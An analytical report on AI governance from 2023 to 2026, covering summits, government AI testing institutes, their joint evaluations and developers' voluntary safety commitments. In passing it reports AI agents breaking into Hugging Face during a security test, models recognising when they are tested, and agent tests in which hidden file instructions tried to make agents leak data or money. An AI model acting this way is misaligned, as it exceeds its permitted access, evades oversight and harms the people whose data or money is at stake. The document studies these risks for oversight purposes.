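A change of owner or government can end a promise. A new owner inherits a company's contracts and licences, and a regulator can hold it to them, but the owner does not have to keep up voluntary commitments. A new government inherits treaties, but it can usually withdraw from them lawfully, as the United States has done several times.

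Repeated cooperation requires each side to put enough weight (d) on the next round, as explained earlier. The following rough comparison of one firm and one state uses invented numbers. Suppose each would gain 2 a year by cheating and lose 2 a year if cooperation collapsed. The firm's investors want a 15 per cent return, so it values next year at 0.87 of this year. It also has a 10 per cent chance each year of failing or being sold to an owner who drops the agreement, so its effective d is 0.87 × 0.9, or 0.78. The state is more patient and values next year at 0.97 of this year, but it has a 15 per cent chance each year of getting a new government that would withdraw, so its effective d is 0.97 × 0.85, or 0.82.

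| Case | Chance of detection (p) | d required | d available | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with inspectors | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Firm that grades itself | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.78 | No, narrowly |
| Firm that grades itself, with a fine of 4 if caught | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.78 | Yes |
| State in an ordinary year | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.82 | Yes, narrowly |
| State with a 50 per cent chance of a hostile new government | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | No, narrowly |

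The fine works by reducing the gain from cheating. A fine of 4 with a one-in-four chance of detection costs the firm 1 on average, so cheating gains it only 1 instead of 2. A fine of 8 would remove the gain, so even a firm that expected to be sold next week would have no reason to cheat. Nobody can impose such a fine on a powerful state. In the last row of the table, even perfect detection fails to deter cheating, because too little future benefit is at stake.

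To deter a firm that doesn't care about the future, the fine must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If an AI developer could make $10 billion by releasing a model before testing it properly, and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $40 billion. That is more than 400 times the total fines FINRA collected from its members in 2015.

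## AI summits and government AI institutes, 2023 to mid-2026

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 and published a joint text at each, but no one could fine a government for breaking a promise it made there. In the same period, some governments also opened institutes to test AI models, linked the institutes in a network and backed a recurring scientific report. All of this grew out of the first summit, at Bletchley Park. By 2025 the summits had largely turned to topics other than safety, while the institutes were still testing models.

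### Four summits and what became of their promises

| Summit | Who backed the main texts | Main promises | What happened by the next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together and meet again | Seoul received a first scientific report and planned a network of institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Build the network; define thresholds for severe risks | The network met before Paris; the thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement |
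| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | India took up the theme of wider access |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Spread the benefits of AI, mostly through voluntary projects | Switzerland is due to host in 2027 |

The leaders at Seoul came from the same ten countries that had backed the statement on testing at Bletchley. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They listed things they "may" do together, such as exchanging tests and monitoring accidents, and said they would share information about models "as appropriate". The next day a larger group of ministers, which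 did not include China, made a more specific promise to work out the level at which a frontier model's risks become severe and discuss the results in France. Sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the summits were already shifting towards adoption and innovation. France called its summit the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five topics. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and had too little on national security.

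Both countries signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration dealt mainly with access, skills and economic growth. A country that has stopped signing summit declarations can therefore return, but this declaration required very little of its signatories.

The network and the scientific report both continued after the summits that proposed them because Britain and a few other governments already had staff to do the work. The thresholds would have required a new negotiation, which nobody had the job of running. But lack of staff is only part of the explanation. The thresholds were also the most contentious of the three proposals, since a threshold might one day oblige a government to stop a company from releasing a model.

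### Small institutes with little law behind them

Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce set up earlier that year and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no statute of its own. The American institute became operational in early 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed within months.

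Most of these bodies were small. In late 2024, CSIS estimated that their annual budgets were typically around $10 million and that established institutes typically had 20 to 30 staff, mostly technical experts. Britain's institute was the exception, with about £50 million ($65 million) a year and, by 2025, more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office, which expected to have about 50 people in its safety unit, was the only member of the future network with regulatory powers.

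The American institute was the most vulnerable to a change of administration, because the Biden administration had created it without an act of Congress and its successor could close it the same way. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to establish the institute in law before the end of the year, but Congress did not.

The British institute doesn't have much legal protection either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It can also lose access through no fault of its own. British ministers feared this in 2026 after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute.

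In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on close collaboration between their institutes. It created no new staff, but it led to something close to a joint team. In late 2024 the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December. According to NIST, they ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. They had done the same with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few weeks earlier. Each government could compare its own results with the other's on the same model, much as American and Soviet scientists had done with the same nuclear explosions in 1988. The larger network has never attempted joint work on unreleased frontier models.

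### A network without an office

Representatives of nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but took part in the network only through the EU. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch also came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

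The Network had no secretariat, no budget of its own and no formal rules for making decisions or admitting members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) thought it was more a gathering of organisations than an organisation itself. The British and American institutes arranged meetings and passed on information, sometimes with help from other agencies such as the US State Department. Members chose which activities to join.

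Donald Trump returned to office two months after the launch, so half of this informal support now depended on an administration that had not chosen to provide it.

### How three institutes got different scores from one model

The Network ran its first joint test before its launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They needed no company's permission because anyone could download the model. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), experts from the three institutes met every week and recorded each choice they made about how to run the model.

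The institutes used three public sets of questions. GSM8K contains maths problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy for such a model, but they cared more about whether three governments would measure it the same way than about the model itself.

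The two institutes' results did not match at first. On the maths problems, Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4 per cent, although both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write before being cut off. Fixing this raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent, which means the testing software had caused 63 of every 1,000 problems to be counted as failures.

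The reading test produced a difference that debugging could not remove:

| Institute | Maths (% correct, final) | Reading (F1 score) | How it prompted the model for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions |

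The F1 score combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct answer that the model gives. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer has two words and the model gives four, including those two, then P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Extra words lower P, so a model can't get a high score by listing every word that might be right.

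The American team had spent longer improving its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Neither score is wrong, because the British score is closer to what an ordinary user would get and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get. But if an international agreement had set a limit at 80, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test and not in the British or Singaporean tests. In a test of dangerous capabilities, careless testing would make a model look safer than it is.

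The Americans also ran the language test, in which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But they had written their examples of reasoning in English, which may have caused part of the gap. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers, and this became the subject of the second exercise.

### Ten languages, then AI agents

Singapore led the main part of the second exercise in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged each answer, and native speakers checked its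 judgments.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. In Kiswahili, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The automatic judge was sometimes unreliable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disagreed with human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and in nearly 19 per cent of cases in Japanese. The safety results are only indicative, because they come from a single run in each language and most languages had few reviewers. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

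The Network published the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. It tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led work, which used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and gave the agents simulated tools so that they could not cause real harm.

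Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A third type was harmless but ambiguous, such as emailing someone when two contacts had the same name, and the safe response was to ask which one the user meant.

The agents passed only about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, and the best result for either model in any language was about 57 per cent, according to the AI Security Institute. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task. Still, agents passed less often than chat models had in the earlier exercises. The automatic judges also did worse than before. According to Adan and colleagues, they disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judging model. Disagreement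 was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise and ran the models themselves. Australia ran models in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in one each. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenyan staff wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform under its own scoring rules. It is unclear from the published reports whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. If they did, the Network could not have given them the computers for it, because it had no money of its own.

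American participation fell quickly. The United States helped lead the first exercise and ran one of its tests alone, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second, and did not take part in the third. The other members continued without it, though mostly on work that Singapore and Britain could lead by themselves.

The Network completed three joint exercises in about eight months and then none in more than a year. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise published by October 2026.

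### Four new names

Between February 2025 and May 2026, governments removed "safety" from the names of four bodies. These changes are a useful test of whether organisations can outlast their founding purpose.

| Body | New name | What carried over | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Ministry, core staff, testing tools, tests of frontier models | A focus on bias and freedom of speech |
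| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 | Place in NIST, agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Its first director and its broader safety mission |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | All ten members, regular meetings, work on test methods | Safety as the stated aim; no new joint tests so far |
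| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium, May 2026 | Members who accept new terms, some earlier work | Safety as the main purpose |

The British government announced its change on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it would run with the Home Office. It had already been doing much of this work. It also continued some broader research on society, including a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. Three years after the institute opened, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before the models were released.

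The American institute changed more than the British one. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the administration did not send its staff to the Paris summit. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, that June, he criticised censorship and regulation carried out in the name of national security. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But it remained the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and it kept testing for the most serious risks. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that both CAISI and the British institute had found security flaws in its products, so some of their work on the same companies' systems had continued after both were renamed.

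Members of the International Network agreed on its new name in San Diego in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became Network Coordinator and in that role helps shape the members' work on measuring AI. Some governments have since applied the new name to older work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), updated in June 2026, uses it for the early 2025 exercise, when the Network still had "safety" in its title.

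In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, how to record settings and scoring rules so that results are comparable, how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance, and how to find bugs. Problems in these areas had led three institutes to get different scores for Llama in 2024. The guidance builds on a NIST document, which suggests that American work still influences the Network even though the United States had dropped out of the joint tests.

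### The consortium that went quiet

The American consortium was different because its members were mostly companies, universities and non-profits. NIST started it alongside the US institute so that outside experts could help write guidelines for testing AI. It began with about 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and grew to more than 280.

For a long time it was hard to tell what these organisations were doing together. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentioned the consortium as a way to work with industry on measurement science that would promote AI.

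NIST relaunched the consortium on 29 May 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, which includes promoting American AI technology. Six task groups now work on draft standards, the risks and validity of AI systems, evaluation methods, the weaknesses of generative AI in intelligence analysis, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST described the last group as a restart of an earlier one, so at least one part of the consortium's original safety work had stopped.

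Earlier work on authenticating digital content and on the skills of AI workers has no task group of its own, though the other groups may still address parts of it.

By Gray's test, the consortium may have been a zombie for much of this time, although NIST's silence doesn't prove the consortium was inactive. Its later history resembles the OEEC's in the 1950s, because the government found it easier to give a dormant body new work than to recruit 280 organisations again. But the OEEC's members negotiated its new role among themselves, while the consortium's members could only accept NIST's terms or leave.

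### Saved by organisation, or only a shell?

The United States refused to sign the Paris text within a month of the change of administration in January 2025, but the US institute stayed open and the Network kept all of its members. One reading is that the cooperation survived because it had standing institutions. A government can decline to sign a declaration with little difficulty, but closing an institute means dealing with its staff, its contracts and the companies that have agreed to work with it. A new government that cares little about the institute will therefore probably keep it and give it other instructions.

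The other reading is that the organizations survived but their original purpose did not. The United States belongs to a network whose joint tests it stopped attending, its consortium stopped reporting any activity, and every body in the table dropped "safety" from its name. On this view, ministers kept the offices because this was easier than closing them, and used them for standards, trade and security.

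Britain's institute remains active. It has more staff than in 2024, publishes often and still tests frontier models when it gets access to them. Its new name mostly describes work it was already doing. The US institute is also still operating, but its purpose has moved closer to national competition, and its staff have worked less with foreign institutes other than the British one.

The Network is harder to judge. It has met at a steady pace, in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul in under two years, but its output has changed from joint tests to guidance and essays. In Gray's scheme, new kinds of output point to change rather than stagnation, and agreeing on a method may be a sensible next step after finding that methods differ. But guidance is easier to produce than a joint test, since no member has to run a model or reveal a weakness in its own methods. If the Network still hasn't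 published a fourth joint test by the end of 2027, stagnation will be the more convincing explanation.

In all of these cases, the work that survived was work the host government wanted for itself. The Trump administration had its own reasons to want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, but it had less use for tests of fraud in Kiswahili. The launch notices between Washington and Moscow survived for a similar reason. Companies also wanted the US institute, as their letters to Congress show. A single federal tester is more convenient for them than fifty state ones. The institute might well have survived with a much smaller staff, and its staff might well have been unable to save it if both the White House and the companies had been hostile.

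Staff still affected how quickly the work could resume or expand. Britain and Canada signed a partnership on the "science of AI safety" in May 2024. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) gives the terms on which they renewed it as a partnership on AI security. They plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, and will explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. They also intend to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The new terms are more ambitious than the original ones, and two governments without working institutes could hardly have agreed to them.

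The new names may make the institutes harder to hold accountable in the long run. If a "safety institute" stops doing safety work, critics can point to its title, but almost any technical activity could count as measurement or innovation. The names matter less for now, because testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons is safety work regardless of the institute's name.

### A report with a secretariat

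The International AI Safety Report is the only product of the Bletchley summit to have had a secretariat almost from the start. Governments there agreed to support a review of the science on frontier AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each full report. Some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD have nominated members of its advisory panel. The secretariat, which is based in the British institute, coordinates the writing and review.

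The United States backed the first report but declined to back the second, which still came out in time for the New Delhi summit. The second report also kept "safety" in its title, although the institute that houses its secretariat had dropped the word from its own name a year earlier.

This is partly because the report needs less from its members than a network of testers does. It draws mainly on published research, so no government can stop it by withholding a model. The secretariat sets deadlines and chases late chapters. However, Britain pays for it, so the report is well protected against an American withdrawal but not a British one. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), by the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls for closer links between this report and similar efforts. It also calls for connecting the Network to the United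 Nations' scientific panel, which could give the institutes' work an audience beyond the Network's ten members.

### Should the Network have a secretariat?

Shortly before the Network's launch in 2024, Adan and colleagues argued for a small secretariat. Individual institutes were organising meetings and projects on top of their own work, and a project could stop if the institute running it got busy. A secretariat could keep files, arrange the next exercise and give other international bodies a single point of contact. A joint fund could also cover costs for members that lack money. Adan and colleagues later recommended that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. Kenya would probably need such a fund to participate in this way.

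Later events support part of this case. The joint tests depended heavily on Singapore and Britain, and none has appeared since July 2025. Someone whose only job was to organise the next one might have prevented the gap.

The 2024 proposal also shows how a secretariat can go wrong. It would probably have given Britain and the United States permanent posts, with one to three other members rotating. CSIS likewise wanted the members that contributed most to have the most say, and urged the United States to earn the leadership. Both ideas were reasonable in November 2024, but adopting them would have given the United States half of the permanent posts and a large say in the Network's direction just before it lost interest in the joint tests.

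Members may also not want a strong centre. The 2024 proposal warned against creating an independent centre of power so early, because the Network works as a place where specialists solve technical problems together. Some results are secret, especially those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government that shares them with one ally may not want ten members to see them. Companies prefer to deal with a few institutes they trust. They might offer less access if they expected their results to circulate more widely, and the Network has no way to pressure them. For these reasons, the proposal advised against seeking pre-release access for the Network as a whole.

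This limits what a secretariat could achieve. Without access to models, a staff of three who organise meetings and edit guidance would not make cheating easier to detect. The historical link between staff and survival also offers little support for such a small office, because it concerns secretariats with more than 50 employees. A closer comparison is the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, which organises meetings but cannot check whether members comply.

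Having Britain as coordinator is inexpensive and took little negotiation, and it works as long as British ministers value the role and the British institute has time for it. Rotating the role would make the Network depend less on one country, but each new coordinator would have to learn the job. The OECD or the United Nations could host an office that no single election would threaten. But either would bring in more governments and probably more diplomats, and the Network's main advantage so far has been that most people at its meetings test models.

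A small joint office seems worth trying. Two or three permanent staff from different members could manage a shared fund and a schedule of joint tests, and the British institute could host them for the first few years. Running the office would cost little compared with the British institute's £50 million. Members could judge it by whether a fourth exercise takes place and whether Kenya runs any of the models.

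## AI developers' promises and joint bodies, 2023 to 2026

Seven AI companies made the industry's first large set of joint promises on frontier AI at the White House on 21 July 2023. One promise was to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Five days later, four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). It was the first joint body devoted to the safety of frontier models.

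### The promises and who checked them

| Promise | What the companies promised | Who checked | How much they kept | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Outside testing, security for models, public reports and five other things | Outside researchers; no official body | Just over half, on average | The administration that had asked for them left office |
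| Anthropic's pledge to pause, September 2023 | To stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic itself | No published score | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To publish a safety framework with limits on risk | Outside researchers; no official body | 12 of 20 companies published one | Weak frameworks and looser revisions |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | To give outside evaluators the access that employees have | The evaluators, within limits | Anthropic mostly, OpenAI partly | The companies control the access |
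| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, outside assessors and a board committee | Nobody named | Too early to score | No penalties or deadlines |

Sixteen companies eventually made the White House commitments. The Biden administration did not appoint anyone to check whether they kept them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored each company against a rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for what it had disclosed. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

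This method can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work but didn't disclose it. The problem is worst for security, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences. The scores therefore measure how much an outsider could confirm, which may be less than the companies did.

The companies had meant these promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. The promises lost their official sponsor when the Trump administration took over in January 2025. Anthropic soon removed a reference to them from its website, then said it still stood by them. No company is known to have withdrawn formally, but companies have little reason to do so when nobody in government is checking whether they keep the promises.

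The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating the level of risk from a model that it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit and four joined later. Publishing a framework was the simplest of these promises to keep, and by late 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies that had done so, or 60 per cent of the signatories.

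In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the frameworks scored only 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify which model capabilities would make them pause. The researchers estimated that a company could score 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices already in use among the 12.

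Each company also set its own limits. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why this can undermine cooperation. It cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When players were uncertain where the danger point was or how bad the disaster would be, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Each player expected the others to hold back, which made contributing look pointless. AI developers are in a similar position when they disagree about which risks are intolerable and don't know how their rivals would respond to a warning.

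It is hard to prove that a company has broken such a promise. In March 2025, for example, Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without its usual safety report, then issued a short one some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

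### A pledge to pause that no rival matched

Anthropic, acting alone, made the most demanding promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it pledged to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It never announced a pause under the pledge, but the policy affected its decisions. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

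Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge after 29 months. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Mengesha describes an earlier provision that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without those safeguards. He considers this a relaxation of the commitment, although he approves of making such conditions public.

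The pledge was fragile because it lacked the reciprocity that sustains repeated cooperation. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what other developers did, so it got nothing in return from OpenAI or Google for keeping the promise. If the pledge had come due, Anthropic would have borne all the losses from a pause while its rivals gained customers. The new policy at least takes this problem into account, but if every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, at most one of them will ever pause.

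The cost of a pause has also grown. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $3.5 billion a month. A pause in training would not waste all of this, because Anthropic could use the computers to serve existing customers. But the company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and shareholders who expect steady growth would add to the pressure to continue.

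### Evaluators with desks at the company

The pledges of September 2026 followed a serious accident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during a security test. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the usual test of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many dangers depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

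On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic announced 33 days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that it had begun to carry out its commitment by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what the six publish but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

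Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Can it publish freely? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for one narrow investigation | No, Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More internal information | Yes, apart from redactions it can dispute |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as level 2 |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR's terms appear to have improved during the negotiations.

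OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its later, weaker promise under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's. He hopes the company will build on this first phase to meet the full commitment.

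Relations between OpenAI's staff and the evaluators had already become tense that autumn. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, and evaluators who work in a company's offices depend on such conversations.

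Of the companies' promises, embedded evaluators come closest to raising the chance of detection, because a team inside the company can notice a problem that nobody chose to report. But the companies choose the evaluators and can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, answer to the whole nuclear industry, and a utility that shut them out would risk losing its insurance.

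### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the four things each company should do:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, with controls to keep them safe.
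2. Set up an internal team to oversee those controls and fix problems.
3. Have an outside party assess how well this works.
4. Appoint independent board members to receive both sets of reports.

The accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece by AI Central. It contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. AI Central also claims that every signatory already did all four things. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press.

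The accord's most consequential part may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could expose them to competition law. Amodei had said that companies would need a narrow government waiver before they could coordinate the pace of development. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord might serve as that waiver, and reports that someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The accord is probably weak protection, because although a president can tell the Justice Department not to bring a case, the Sherman Act lets private plaintiffs sue.

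Ten companies made another set of promises in Paris on 9 November, alongside France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

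The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the groundwork for the new declaration. The Seoul text was therefore not forgotten, but its signatories still felt the need to make similar promises again. OpenAI and Anthropic had now promised outside testing four times in a little over three years: in July 2023, twice in September 2026, and in Paris. The promises became more demanding, since the 2023 one only required letting outsiders test a model before its release, while the embedded-evaluator pledges also covered access to the company itself.

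### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum has lasted as long as the first White House promises and has had staff for most of that time. In *Our purpose*, its four founding companies planned a charter, an executive board, a working group, shared funding and an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds. In October 2023 they appointed Chris Meserole, a technology policy researcher, as the Forum's first executive director and published a first update on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

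They also created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. It was to fund academic research into ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The companies asked an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to distribute the money with advice from independent experts, grant specialists and company representatives, according to Mobile World Live's *heavyweights eye bolstered ai security with safety fund*. This gave researchers some distance from the companies whose models they might criticise. But $10 million is small for this industry, since Anthropic's computing commitments alone come to that much about every two hours at the reported rate.

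Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum required each new member to show that it was building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into them. This requirement keeps out companies that only want the label, which were a problem for Responsible Care, but it also keeps out smaller developers and most critics.

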